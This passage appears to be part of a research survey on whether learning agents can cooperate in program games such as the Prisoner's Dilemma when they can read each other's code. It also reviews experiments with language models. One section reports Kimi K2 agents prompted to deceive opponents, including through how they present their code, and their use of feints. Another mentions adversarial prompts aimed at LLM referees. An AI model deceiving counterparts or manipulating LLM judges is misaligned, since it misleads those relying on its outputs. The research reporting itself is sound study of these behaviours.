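Meulemans and colleagues give their agents hypotheses about the whole universe, including the agents themselves, so the agents predict their own moves as well as what they will observe. Such an agent can notice that similar agents tend to behave alike, and can treat its own choice as evidence about a similar opponent's choice.

Suppose an agent thinks that its opponent will make the same move as itself with probability q. It expects 3q from cooperating and 5(1 − q) + q = 5 − 4q from defecting, so it expects more from cooperating when q is above 5/7, or about 71%. The agent can form this belief without seeing any code, from past observations and a preference for simple hypotheses. A universe with two copies of one program has a shorter description than one with two unrelated programs, so the agent gives it a higher probability from the start.

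Meulemans and colleagues prove that if such agents have a grain of truth, they converge to a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is nearly optimal given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its moves and the others' moves are correlated. They also prove that a suitable prediction method exists, the Reflective Universal Inductor, which covers all computable universes and is an alternative to reflective oracles.

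The equilibrium is subjective because the convergence theorem makes an agent's predictions accurate only for what happens, not for what would have happened after a move it never makes. An agent that always defects could go on believing that the others would not have returned its cooperation. Meulemans and colleagues need additional conditions to show that the agents approach an equilibrium based on the true similarities between them.

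### Testing promises instead of predicting opponents

A learner can avoid the grain-of-truth problem if its hypotheses do not have to describe the opponent. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) takes this approach. Each hypothesis consists only of a recommended option and a promised reward for each decision, as in "cooperate, and you will get 3". For each decision, the agent chooses an option and estimates the reward it will get.

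They call an agent a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two requirements. First, it must not overestimate its rewards in the long run. If eₜ is its estimate and rₜ its reward in round t, the average of eₜ − rₜ over the first T rounds must not stay above zero as T grows. The other requirement concerns hypotheses that promise more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds. The agent has to test such a hypothesis by following its recommendation in some set of rounds M. If hₜ is the promised reward, the hypothesis has the record

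sum over the tested rounds t in M of (rₜ − hₜ),

and the agent may keep rejecting it only if this record falls towards minus infinity. In other words, the agent can ignore a tempting promise only if its tests keep showing that the promise is false.

An auction produces agents of this kind. Each hypothesis has an account, and in each round it bids the reward it promises, up to its balance. The agent follows the highest bidder, subtracts the promised reward from that account, and adds the reward it actually receives. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money. All accounts also get a small allowance, which never stops but becomes negligible on average, so that the agent retests every rejected hypothesis from time to time. The agent needs slightly more computing time than its hypotheses, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. An opponent as complex as the agent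 is therefore too complex to be one of its hypotheses, but this does no harm, because no hypothesis has to predict the opponent.

The theory deals only with the reward an agent gets, not with what another option would have given. In an example that shows why, an agent can take 1/2 for certain or choose an option that gives 1 if the agent's program takes the 1/2, and nothing otherwise. The second option seems to have been worth more each time the agent takes the 1/2, but the agent gets nothing when it chooses that option. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take the 1/2 nearly every time.

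Oesterheld and colleagues then let two such agents play the same game repeatedly. The agents see only their available moves, not each other's code, and each cares only about the reward in the current round. This gives another folk theorem. If an outcome, including one with coordinated moves, gives both players more than they could guarantee themselves with a fixed move, then there are two boundedly rational inductive agents whose moves settle arbitrarily close to it. Conversely, each agent always gets at least its guaranteed amount on average, which is 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

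The agents can cooperate even though neither cares about later rounds. In a simple example, both always estimate a payoff of 3 and cooperate in nearly every round. In a few rounds, agent 1 tests a hypothesis that predicts more than 3, and agent 2 happens to defect in exactly those rounds. Agent 1 then gets at most 1, so its payoff falls short of the prediction by more than 2. In other rounds, the agents swap roles. If the tests become rarer over time but never stop, both agents meet the requirements and average 3.

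The construction works only because of this timing. If agent 1 tested "defect, and you will get 4" while agent 2 was cooperating, agent 1 would get 5, more than promised, and could not keep rejecting the hypothesis. The theorem shows that suitable agents exist, but not that agents with independently chosen tests will cooperate. It also allows agents that defect together 99% of the time and cooperate together 1%, for an average of 1.02 each.

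### A population whose members die

The results so far concern a fixed group of players who meet repeatedly. Kosoy also suggested the mortal population game, a model closer to her population proposal. It has one large population for each role in the base game. In each round, every agent plays the game once against agents drawn at random from the other populations, without seeing their code or past, and adds the result to its memory. Each agent then dies with probability 1 − γ, and a newborn with an empty memory replaces it. With γ = 0.99, agents play 100 games on average.

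An agent's policy gives the probability of each move for every possible memory. We describe a population at a given moment by the share of its members that has each memory. A round of play and deaths updates these shares. At a fixed point, the shares stay the same, although individual agents keep ageing and dying.

At least one fixed point exists for any choice of policies. The proof has four steps:

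1. At a fixed point, the share of agents that have played exactly t games must be (1 − γ)γᵗ, because a share γ of each age group survives to the next round. It is therefore enough to consider populations with these ages.
2. The set of such populations is convex and compact, which roughly means that it contains all mixtures of its members and has no gaps or missing edges.
3. A small change in the populations before a round makes only a small difference afterwards, so the change from one round to the next is continuous.
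4. Schauder's fixed-point theorem states that a continuous map from such a set to itself leaves at least one point unchanged.

The sizes of the age groups converge to the shares in step 1 from any starting point, and the gap shrinks by a factor of γ each round. Whether the memories also stabilize is an open question.

At a fixed point, an agent's opponents choose each move with the same probabilities in every round, independently of what happened before. Even if every agent picks its first move by a coin flip and repeats it for life, the moves an agent faces still look like a series of coin flips, because it meets a new opponent each round. Many simple learners eventually find the best response to such a series. If all agents are learners of this kind, then as γ approaches 1, nearly all of them have enough experience to respond well, and average play approaches a Nash equilibrium of the base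 game.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means the population defects. Cooperating cannot change how others treat an agent, because its current opponent chooses without knowing its move and later opponents never learn of it. Cooperation requires a link between an agent's behaviour and how others treat it, such as repeated meetings with the same opponent or access to its code.

### Haggling with the same opponent

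*Infra-Bayesian haggling* describes two agents that play the same game indefinitely. The idea comes from Kosoy, whose theory of infra-Bayesianism deals with learning from incomplete hypotheses. Each agent knows its own payoffs and sees the other's past moves, but not its code. Each also has a finite list of hypotheses, which may differ from the other's.

A hypothesis is a small machine with a finite number of states. For each state and each move by the agent, it specifies which moves the opponent might make, without giving probabilities. Its value is again the average payoff that it guarantees the agent. One hypothesis on every list says that anything can happen, and its value in the Prisoner's Dilemma is 1. Each agent proceeds as follows:

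1. Remove every hypothesis that past play contradicts.
2. Among the rest, pick one with the highest value, at random if there are several.
3. Follow the best policy for that hypothesis until the opponent makes a move that contradicts it, and then start again.

The agents are optimists who begin with high demands and lower them when reality disagrees. Suppose that both have these four hypotheses:

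- "My opponent always cooperates." The best policy is to defect, for a payoff of 5.
- "My opponent cooperates as long as I alternate between cooperating and defecting." Alternating pays 4 on average.
- "Whenever I cooperate, my opponent cooperates." Cooperating pays 3.
- "Anything can happen." Defecting guarantees 1.

Both agents demand 5 and defect in round 1, so both drop the first hypothesis. In round 2, both demand 4 and cooperate as the first move of an alternating pattern, which fits the second hypothesis. In round 3, both defect, which contradicts it. From round 4, both demand 3 and cooperate. Nothing contradicts their hypotheses again, so they cooperate forever.

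A small difference between the agents changes the outcome. Suppose agent 2 replaces the second hypothesis with a more modest one, worth 3.67, that its opponent cooperates as long as agent 2 defects only every third time. Suppose agent 2 also has the hypothesis, worth 1.5, that its opponent will cooperate at least every other time if agent 2 always cooperates.

| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Payoffs |
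|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | demands 5, defects | demands 5, defects | 1, 1 |
| 2 | demands 4, cooperates | demands 3.67, cooperates | 3, 3 |
| 3 | demands 4, defects | demands 3.67, cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 4 | demands 4, cooperates | demands 1.5, cooperates | 3, 3 |
| 5 | demands 4, defects | demands 1.5, cooperates | 5, 0 |

Agent 1's defection in round 3 contradicts agent 2's demand for 3.67 and its hypothesis that cooperation always brings cooperation. Agent 2 lowers its demand to 1.5, and rounds 4 and 5 then repeat forever, giving agent 1 an average of 4 and agent 2 an average of 1.5. The outcome is Pareto efficient but very unequal, because the agent with the more modest demand lowered it first. If agent 2 did not have the hypothesis worth 1.5, it would defect in round 4. That would contradict agent 1's remaining optimistic hypotheses too, and both would defect from round 5.

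Short lists like these run out quickly, so haggling relies on a large supply of what the post calls password hypotheses. Under each one, an agent expects its opponent to start cooperating once the agent has played a particular sequence of moves, the password. Early conflict contradicts few of these hypotheses, because the agent has not yet played most of the sequences. The agents cannot see each other's passwords, but they keep trying new ones. Suppose one agent begins a four-move password in round 8 and the other begins a two-move password in round 10. Both finish in round 11 and cooperate from round 12 onward, since neither finds a reason to stop.

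### What is proved about haggling

The post proves a guarantee for a single agent. If any hypothesis on the agent's list is true, its average payoff is at least the value of that hypothesis in the limit as the agent becomes more patient. The proof assumes that the machines are resettable, meaning the agent can always return them to their starting state. Grim trigger is not resettable, because it defects forever after a single defection by the other player.

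The proof also has to show that the agent loses little payoff while acting on false hypotheses. While a false hypothesis still fits, the agent passes through the states of its machine. Each time it returns to an earlier state, it has completed a loop that the opponent could have repeated forever without contradicting the hypothesis. The average payoff over the loop must therefore be about as high as the hypothesis guarantees, which is at least the value of the true hypothesis. Only the steps between loops can give a lower payoff, and a machine with few states allows few of them.

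No one has proved that two haggling agents reach an efficient outcome. The post conjectures that either their play comes close to a Pareto-optimal outcome, or one agent falls back on the strategy with the best guaranteed payoff and the other responds as well as it can. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the second outcome is mutual defection. The fallback is most likely if one agent has far fewer ambitious hypotheses than the other, because that agent soon reaches the hypothesis that anything can happen, which nothing can contradict.

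The post presents its argument as an informal sketch for a toy model that leaves out random behaviour. In that model, an opponent that defects at random 10% of the time fits only hypotheses that don't predict when it will defect, such as the hypothesis that anything can happen. Kosoy, who notes that she is not impartial, wrote in a review that there is not yet even a rigorous conjecture. She still thinks the idea could be key to understanding how agents interact, because the outcomes it predicts are usually efficient, whereas the folk theorem allows almost any outcome.

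With three or more players, haggling can fail even according to the sketch. Two players may stop haggling once they find that together they can secure their current demands whatever the third does. In one of the post's examples, Alice and Bob settle this way although another outcome would have been better for everyone.

### Partners that never settle down

Haggling works only if the opponent's behaviour becomes clear within a reasonable time. In *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) show what happens when it doesn't. Their learner, Alice, knows the payoffs and sees her partner Bob's past moves, but not his strategy. They judge her by a long-run version of policy regret, which compares her with the best strategy in some fixed set.

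Existing algorithms can do well if Bob is flexible, meaning that Alice can learn roughly how well a strategy does in the long run from a trial of some fixed length, whatever has happened before. But many ordinary learners are not flexible. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game where they have to match, and Bob uses fictitious play, which responds as well as possible to the average of all Alice's past moves. If Alice has made one move 1,000 times, she has to make the other about 1,000 times before Bob follows, so a fair trial takes longer the more they have already played.

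Loftin and Oliehoek therefore consider a weaker condition. Bob is open-ended if Alice can commit to any of her strategies at any time and eventually get the same long-run average payoff as if she had used it from the start, so that no early mistake does permanent harm. Fictitious play meets this condition in games where both players have the same payoffs.

Even so, no algorithm succeeds against every open-ended partner. The proof uses a game with N possible moves, at least three, in which Alice gets 1 if she and Bob make the same move and 0 otherwise. For any learning algorithm, there is an open-ended Bob against whom Alice's average falls short of the best fixed move by at least

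½ · ( (N − 2)/N − δ )²,

where δ can be as small as we like. Ignoring δ, the shortfall is about 0.06 for three moves, 0.32 for ten and 0.48 for a hundred. Bob keeps increasing the time for which Alice has to stick to one move before he settles down, so she never finds out what any move would pay in the long run.

This does not contradict the guarantee for haggling, which applies only if a resettable machine with a fixed number of states describes the opponent correctly. A partner that keeps extending the trial period without limit needs more and more memory, so Kosoy's restriction to constant-memory programs would exclude such a partner. The restriction would not exclude grim trigger, which needs only two states, so a theorem would have to rule out permanent punishment separately.

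### Populations with shared conventions

In *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate*, Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024) look for assumptions that make cooperation learnable. They assume that agents cannot read each other's source code, as is likely if different companies built them. A newcomer has to cooperate with members of an existing population. They assume that each member is consistent, meaning that it has low external regret against any partner. They also assume that any two members are compatible, meaning that together they do about as well as in some Nash equilibrium of the base game, where no other Nash equilibrium would be better for both.

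These assumptions are not enough for a newcomer to succeed at the first meeting, because the population may rely on arbitrary conventions. In one example, members begin with a "handshake", a sequence of moves that signals their payoffs to the partner, and then play an agreed equilibrium. If the partner's moves do not match any known handshake, members switch to a cautious learning algorithm for the rest of the game, whether the partner is an impostor or a newcomer who has never seen the handshake.

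The newcomer can learn the conventions by watching members play each other. Copying them perfectly would take too many examples, because a member's next move can depend on the whole history, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the game. Loftin and colleagues show that far fewer examples are enough if the newcomer copies a member only until the pair's average play is close to an efficient equilibrium. The newcomer then commits to a strategy that gives a consistent partner no reason to switch, except to something better for the partner. If members are consistent but not compatible, they may always settle on poor outcomes with each other, and then the newcomer cannot learn how to cooperate even from unlimited examples.

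This success means little for the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the only Nash equilibrium of the base game is mutual defection, so a population that always defects counts as compatible. Loftin and colleagues point out that consistency rules out mutual cooperation in this game, since any player who cooperates has external regret. Their result helps when agents need to agree on one of several good equilibria, but not when the only equilibrium is bad.

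### What a theorem about visible code would have to show

Haggling agents maintain an outcome because they keep meeting each other. In a population, each agent meets a new agent every round, so two agents who have reached an agreement may never meet again. *Infra-Bayesian haggling* notes that this case needs a new idea even if agents can see each other's memories. It suggests hypotheses in which increasingly large shares of the population are cooperative.

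Visible memories could help sustain cooperation in a mortal population. Let γ be 0.99, and suppose that newborns defect in their first 20 games while they try out greedy hypotheses, and that everyone older cooperates. About 18% of the agents are then newborns. If nobody can see an opponent's memory, a newborn earns about 4.3 per game by defecting, so it has no reason to lower its demands. The older agents would also do better by defecting, and cooperation breaks down. If the older agents can read in a newborn's memory that it is about to defect, and defect in return, the newborn earns only 1 per game, while the older agents earn about 2.6. The newborn's greedy hypotheses fail, and it learns to cooperate.

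A proof would first have to show that agents can read each other's programs well enough to predict their behaviour. The older agents in the example have limited time to work out what a newborn will do, and its program is as complex as their own. An incomplete hypothesis, such as "agents that have played fewer than 20 games defect", might be enough, but it has to remain true while the opponents are also learning.

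The theorem would also need a new explanation of how the population settles down. In the mortal population game, an agent learns to respond well because its opponents' moves do not depend on what it has done. Once opponents can read an agent's memory, their moves depend on everything it has done. This makes cooperation possible, but the argument that a fixed point is a Nash equilibrium no longer works. Visible memories also allow permanent punishment, so the theorem would have to assume that agents forgive.

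Finally, the theorem would have to explain why the population does not remain in mutual defection, where no agent has any regret. The population may be able to escape, because agents that recognise each other and cooperate only among themselves earn more than the defectors around them, as MIRROR did in Howard's tournament. But MIRROR recognised exact copies of itself, and learners with different experiences are not exact copies because their memories differ. The theorem still needs a test that learners could discover for themselves, that accepts learners with different memories, and that a defector could not pass.

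## What do language models and trained networks do in these games?

For most of the subject's history, people wrote the programs by hand. In 2013, Alex Mennen ran a tournament on the forum LessWrong with 21 entries. Each entry was a single function in Scheme, a language that makes it easy for a program to inspect or run another program's text. The function received its opponent's source code and had ten seconds to return C or D. Every program played one Prisoner's Dilemma against each of the other 20.

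If a program crashed, ran out of time or returned anything other than cooperate or defect, it scored as if it had cooperated, and its opponent scored as if the program had defected. Mennen chose this rule so that nobody would benefit from stalling or from making an opponent stall. He also allowed only one entry per person and banned copying, because otherwise the largest group of CliqueBots would have won.

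Margaret Sy won with 39 points, ahead of entries with 38 and 36. All three programs ignored the opponent's code and chose at random. Sy's defected about 80% of the time, and the other two flipped a fair coin. Random programs are hard to handle for programs that simulate their opponents, because they can cooperate in the simulation and then defect in the real game.

But luck decided much of the ranking. Three entries that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28, a wider spread than the gap between first and third place. One participant later ran the tournament another 100 times and averaged the results. The three cooperators each scored 26.1, and Sy's program fell to third with 34.95. A program by an entrant called Quinn came first with 37.08, and one that had defected against everybody in the original tournament came second.

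Quinn's program cooperated with the three programs that always cooperated. Against every other program, it waited nine seconds and then defected. An opponent that simulated it twice would exceed its own ten-second limit and get 0 instead of the 1 point for mutual defection. Quinn's program got 1 point either way, so the delay lowered its rivals' scores but not its own. Mennen's rule removed the incentive to stall in a single game, but not in a tournament, where players also gain when their rivals score less.

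Sy's program does not match Oesterheld's recollection of an early tournament, in which he thought the winner had contained the expected words and then defected. The program that came second in the reruns is a partial match. Another entry cooperated with that program because its code contained the word "quine", but that program defected. Entrants' descriptions of their own programs were no more reliable. One entrant announced a program that would cooperate only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot, but submitted one that defected against exactly those programs.

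People in the tournament struggled to write programs that read each other well. One entry crashed whenever it simulated certain opponents, because the code ran differently inside a simulation. We can learn little about equilibrium from the tournament, because nobody could revise a program after seeing the others.

### Can a language model predict what a program will do?

Language models can now write and read such programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested how well models read code. Their benchmark, SPARC, contains 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, taken from a public Python library. The strategies average 76 lines of code, and 85 of the 239 use random numbers. The model sees a strategy's code and predicts whether the strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. Running the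 code gives the correct answer.

A model might recognise a strategy by its name, so Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner prepared two more versions of the code. The first has no comments and uses meaningless class names. The second also replaces function and variable names with random strings. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The other models were told to reason step by step.

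| Model | Original code | Class names hidden | All names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 86.7 | 85.9 | 83.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3 | 87.6 | 81.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 83.8 | 83.8 | 78.8 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 83.4 | 87.1 | 78.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder (32B) | 83.0 | 80.1 | 75.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6 | 84.2 | 83.4 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 82.2 | 78.8 | 68.9 |
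| GPT-4o Mini | 80.1 | 78.4 | 72.2 |
| Mistral Small (24B) | 79.7 | 80.1 | 73.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 75.1 | 75.1 | 65.6 |

The ordinary models did worse without step-by-step reasoning. Mistral Small got only 40.2% right on the original code. Replacing all the names lowered the best models' scores by a few points, but lowered GPT-4.1 Nano's by 13. Every model in the table dates from 2025 or earlier, so the figures do not show what current models can do.

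Suppose that a reader cooperates exactly when it predicts that its opponent will cooperate, and that its predictions are right with probability a, whatever program it reads. Cooperating with this reader has a higher expected payoff than defecting if a is above 5/7, or about 71%. The calculation is the same as for an agent that expects a similar opponent to match its move with probability a. At o4-mini's accuracy of 84.2%, a cooperator gets 2.53 on average and a defector gets 1.63. Ten of the twelve models are above the threshold on the code with all names replaced.

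But SPARC is easier than a program game in two ways. Its strategies respond only to past moves, so the model doesn't have to predict what an opponent will do after reading the model's own program. Also, nobody wrote the strategies to mislead a reader.

Deception matters more when the reader is a language model. *The Open Strategy Dictator Game* proposes an experiment in which players share their strategies openly and language models act as referees. A commenter objected that players would end up writing adversarial prompts, since the best strategy would be whatever text makes a language model favour its author, regardless of what the opponent wrote. The commenter suggested going back to programs. That helps if an ordinary program reads the code, but a language model can also be influenced by the code's comments.

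### Programs that models write for each other

In their second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had two copies of Kimi K2 play against each other for ten "meta-rounds". In each meta-round, each copy wrote a Python program, and the two programs then played ten rounds of a base game, with each program receiving the other's source code as input. Before writing its next program, each copy saw its opponent's previous program and the results so far. It first described its strategy in words, which the opponent did not see, and then turned the description into code.

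The base games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs used here, and the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gains 1 point for taking a coin of their own colour and loses 2 when the opponent takes one. Cooperating therefore means leaving coins of the other player's colour alone.

Each copy of Kimi K2 had one of three aims. Selfish agents aimed to maximise their payoff. Cooperative agents aimed to maximise it without deceiving or exploiting the opponent. Deceptive agents were told to mislead the opponent where this helped, including through how they presented their code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran every pairing ten times.

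All three kinds of agent generally scored highest against a cooperative partner. Selfish and deceptive agents exploited cooperative ones, but only moderately, and the deceptive agents did not clearly outscore their opponents. Selfish agents did best in the Coin Game, while the results in the Prisoner's Dilemma depended on which agents were paired.

GPT-4o classified each program by how it responded to the opponent's previous one. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences, and sometimes copied part of the opponent's program. Deceptive agents made the most attempts at exploitation and were the only ones to use feints with any frequency. After the first meta-round, GPT-4o judged only 9.9% of programs to be unrelated to what the opponent had done. These labels are not fully independent evidence, because GPT-4o also read the agents' descriptions of their strategies and could easily label a feint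 when a deceptive agent announced it there.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also measured how much each program used its opponent's code while running, by tracing where that input went. Use was highest in the first meta-round and then fell sharply. The programs became simpler in the Prisoner's Dilemma, as the agents settled on variants of tit for tat that respond to past moves, but more complex in the Coin Game. One deceptive agent wrote a program that tried each of its possible moves, simulated a greedy reply by the opponent, and picked the move with the best resulting score.

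Most of the reading took place between games, when the model studied the last program and wrote a new one. The programs relied increasingly on the history of play. Tit for tat can sustain cooperation over ten rounds without access to code, so cooperation in this experiment is weak evidence that visible code helps. A better test would use a one-shot base game or a comparison with agents that cannot see each other's programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite one earlier experiment, in which Adrian Hutter (2020) found that reinforcement-learning agents with transparent policies did not converge to cooperation.

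### Cooperative, deceptive and selfish populations

To see which aims would last, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner put the average payoffs from these pairings into a model of evolution called replicator dynamics. Let xᵢ be the share of the population with aim i, and let Aᵢⱼ be the average payoff of an agent with aim i against one with aim j. The shares change at the rate

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ · [ (Ax)ᵢ − x·Ax ],

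where (Ax)ᵢ is the average payoff of aim i in the current population and x·Ax is the average payoff overall. An aim spreads if it earns more than average. For example, if all three aims start with a third of the population and earn 2.0, 2.2 and 2.7, the average is 2.3. The third aim's share then grows at an initial rate of 0.4/3, or about 0.13 per unit of time.

In the Coin Game, the selfish agents took over from every mixed starting point. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and of deceptive agents were both stable, so the result depends on the starting share of each type. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperative agents do better in the Prisoner's Dilemma because tit for tat is easy to program, whereas the Coin Game requires reasoning about space and time.

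They call these outcomes approximate program equilibria, but the test is much weaker than the definition of a program equilibrium. A stable population has to resist only agents with the other two aims, rather than every possible program, and only at the average payoffs those agents earned in the experiment. The agents' shares of the population change, but the agents don't learn and the payoff table stays fixed.

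### Writing a best response to a program

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to repeatedly rewrite each player's program to suit the other's. The paper argues that neural networks are a poor format for agents that read each other. A network can have millions of parameters, and two networks that behave alike can have very different parameters. Source code is shorter and has a structure that language models can follow.

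Their algorithm, programmatic iterated best response, works as follows:

1. Give both agents an initial program.
2. Hold agent 2's program fixed and show its code to the language model, which writes a program for agent 1.
3. Test the new program for errors, then run it against agent 2's program for several episodes.
4. Turn the error messages, moves and rewards into written feedback, and use the feedback to revise the model's prompt. Lin and colleagues call this a textual gradient, because it indicates how to change the prompt, much as a gradient indicates how to change a number.
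5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, keep agent 1's last program, and record the two agents' total payoff.
6. Swap the agents' roles and continue. At the end, return the recorded pair of programs with the highest total.

Lin and colleagues used o4-mini throughout. They first tested the method on three games in which two agents each choose one of three actions and always receive the same payoff. The hardest is the Climbing Game:

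| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Row 2** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **Row 3** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The agents immediately reached the best outcome, 11 each. They also did so in a simpler coordination game, where the best outcome was 3 each, but needed one update in a game that penalises some matching choices.

Exact best responses alone do not always reach 11 in the Climbing Game. Suppose the agents start at row 3 and column 3, where each gets 5. The column player's best response is column 2, for 6 each. The row player then moves to row 2, for 7 each, and the process stops there because neither can improve alone. But if either agent starts with row 1 or column 1, the other's best response gives 11 each. The immediate success may reflect a favourable starting program, or a language model that aimed for 11 because it had a description of the game.

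The other test was level-based foraging, where two agents move around a grid to collect food. Lin and colleagues used a version in which the agents must load each item together, and they added a penalty to encourage faster collection. The best runs came close to the highest total observed, about 0.554, but the average varied widely and fell in the later stages. Some updates produced programs that did not run. The algorithm returned the pair from the 16th update because it had the highest score. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not yet stable.

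The agents' interests coincide in all of these tasks, so no agent has a reason to defect. The language model reads the opponent's code and writes a program for that opponent, but the final programs do not receive each other's code when they run. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is always the best response to a program that does not receive its opponent's code.

The final selection step would not help either. If both agents started by cooperating, agent 1 would switch to defection, for a total of 5 (5 for agent 1 and 0 for agent 2). Agent 2 would then defect too, for a total of 2. The algorithm would return the pair with the total of 5, in which agent 1 exploits agent 2. Choosing the highest total makes sense when the agents share a payoff, but an exploited player would not accept the result.

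### Players that are lists of numbers

*Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) replaces each player's program with a list of numbers, called parameters, that the player chooses. A fixed formula turns both players' parameters into a probability of cooperating for each. The game is "open-source" if a player's probability also depends on the opponent's parameters. Each player can then improve by gradient ascent, changing their parameters in small steps that raise their own payoff.

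In the simplest version, player i chooses one number θᵢ between −5 and 5 and cooperates with probability

pᵢ = σ(θᵢ + γθⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here θⱼ is the opponent's number, and the coupling γ is how strongly a player responds to it. When γ is zero, each player's behaviour depends only on their own number, but when γ is positive, raising that number also makes the opponent more likely to cooperate.

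To find when gradient ascent leads towards cooperation, start at θ₁ = θ₂ = 0, where both players cooperate half the time. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, player 1 expects

U₁ = 3p₁p₂ + 5(1 − p₁)p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

1. If only p₁ rises, U₁ changes at the rate −(1 + p₂), which is −1.5 at the starting point. Cooperating more is costly in itself.
2. If only p₂ rises, U₁ changes at the rate 4 − p₁, which is 3.5. Player 1 gains when the opponent cooperates more.
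3. The slope of σ at zero is 1/4, so raising θ₁ changes p₁ at the rate 1/4 and p₂ at the rate γ/4.
4. Together, raising θ₁ changes U₁ at the rate (−1.5 + 3.5γ)/4.

The rate is positive when γ is above 3/7, or about 0.43. At γ = 0.2 it is −0.2, so both players lower their numbers and move towards defection. At γ = 0.7 it is about 0.24, so both move towards cooperation. For any symmetric game with two moves, the threshold is

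γ* = (T + P − R − S) / (R + T − P − S),

provided that the denominator is positive.

Todorov and colleagues checked this in four games, trying 100 values of γ between 0 and 1.5 with 20 random starting points for each. The observed transitions were close to the predicted thresholds, which were 0 for the Stag Hunt, 1/7 for Chicken, 3/7 for the Prisoner's Dilemma and 5/7 for a harsher version of it. They counted a transition as soon as average cooperation exceeded 50%, so the experiment tests which way the players move from the midpoint, not whether they reach full cooperation.

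### From the first step to an equilibrium

Just above the threshold, gradient ascent does not lead to full cooperation. If both players always have the same probability p of cooperating, p stops changing when γ = (1 + p)/(4 − p). At γ = 0.5, this happens when each cooperates two thirds of the time.

Even that outcome is unstable. If the players' starting numbers differ slightly, the gap grows until player 1 is at 5 and player 2 is close to −5. Player 1 then cooperates about 92% of the time and gets 0.31, while player 2 cooperates 8% of the time and gets 4.55. Player 1 could get about 1 by jumping to −5, but gradient ascent does not make that jump because slightly lowering player 1's number makes player 1 worse off.

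Full cooperation is an equilibrium only if neither player can gain by deviating, even by a large amount. Todorov and colleagues test this by fixing one player's number at 5 and calculating the other's payoff for every possible number. At γ = 1.5, no number gives a higher payoff than 5, so full cooperation is an equilibrium. At γ = 0.7 it is not, although gradient ascent initially points towards it. The same calculation for other values of γ gives the following results.

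| Coupling γ | Best number for the player | Player cooperates | Opponent cooperates | Player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 1% | 99% | 4.96 |
| 0.5 | about −5 | 8% | 92% | 4.55 |
| 0.7 | about −4.7 | 24% | 85% | 3.96 |
| 0.9 | about −3.7 | 69% | 84% | 3.10 |
| 1.5 | 5 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 3.00 |

Full cooperation becomes an equilibrium only when the coupling reaches just over 0.9, about twice the value at which gradient ascent changes direction. At γ = 1, the two players always cooperate with equal probability.

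At γ = 1.5, the value in the main experiments, each player has more influence over the opponent's move than over their own. If player 1 drops from 5 to −5 while player 2 stays at 5, player 1 still cooperates 92% of the time, but player 2's cooperation falls to 8%, so player 1's payoff falls from 3 to 0.31. The formula works like a very strong commitment to respond to the other player, but the researchers impose it on the players.

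Todorov and colleagues also let players learn the formula, by replacing θᵢ + γθⱼ with αθᵢ + βθⱼ plus the output of a neural network with four hidden units. The network's output has zero slope at the midpoint, so the initial direction depends only on the ratio β/α, which takes the place of γ.

The players reached high payoffs with α and β fixed at 1 and 1.5, as they had in the simple model with γ = 1.5. They also reached high payoffs when they started with these values and could change them. When α and β both started at zero, the players did not reliably reach cooperation. Todorov and colleagues ran each condition with five random seeds.

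The likely reason is that the opponent responds to a player's θ but not to α or β, which affect only the player's own move. A player who starts to respond to the opponent therefore gets nothing in return, and cooperating more always lowers the player's payoff by itself. In a full program game, the opponent could also read the player's rule for responding and reward the player for adopting a cooperative one.

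### Comparison with a population of learners

In Kosoy's population proposal, agents learn from many encounters with changing opponents whose code they can read. Each of the experiments covers only part of this setup.

| | Opponents | What carries over between encounters | Limit on computing time | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 tournament | 20 unfamiliar programs | Nothing | 10 seconds | None |
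| Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner | The same opponent for ten meta-rounds | Its last program and the past results | Not part of the payoffs | None |
| Lin and colleagues | One partner with the same payoffs | The partner's program and written feedback | Not part of the payoffs | None |
| Todorov and colleagues | One opponent with the same kind of formula | The players' parameters | None | The initial direction of learning, and a test for equilibrium |

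Only the 2013 programs faced many unfamiliar opponents under a time limit, and they could not learn. The agents that could learn kept playing the same opponent, so what they learned may be specific to it. None of the experiments comes with a regret bound. The theorem about γ covers the first small steps from one starting point and does not bound the payoff a learner loses over a long sequence.

Other research deals with opponents that keep learning. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) describes agents that anticipate how others will learn and steer them towards better equilibria. The paper reports that some earlier methods calculate how a change in the agent's own behaviour would alter the opponent's next learning step. These methods need a model of how the opponent learns, whereas a program that reads its opponent's code needs to know how the opponent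 will act now.

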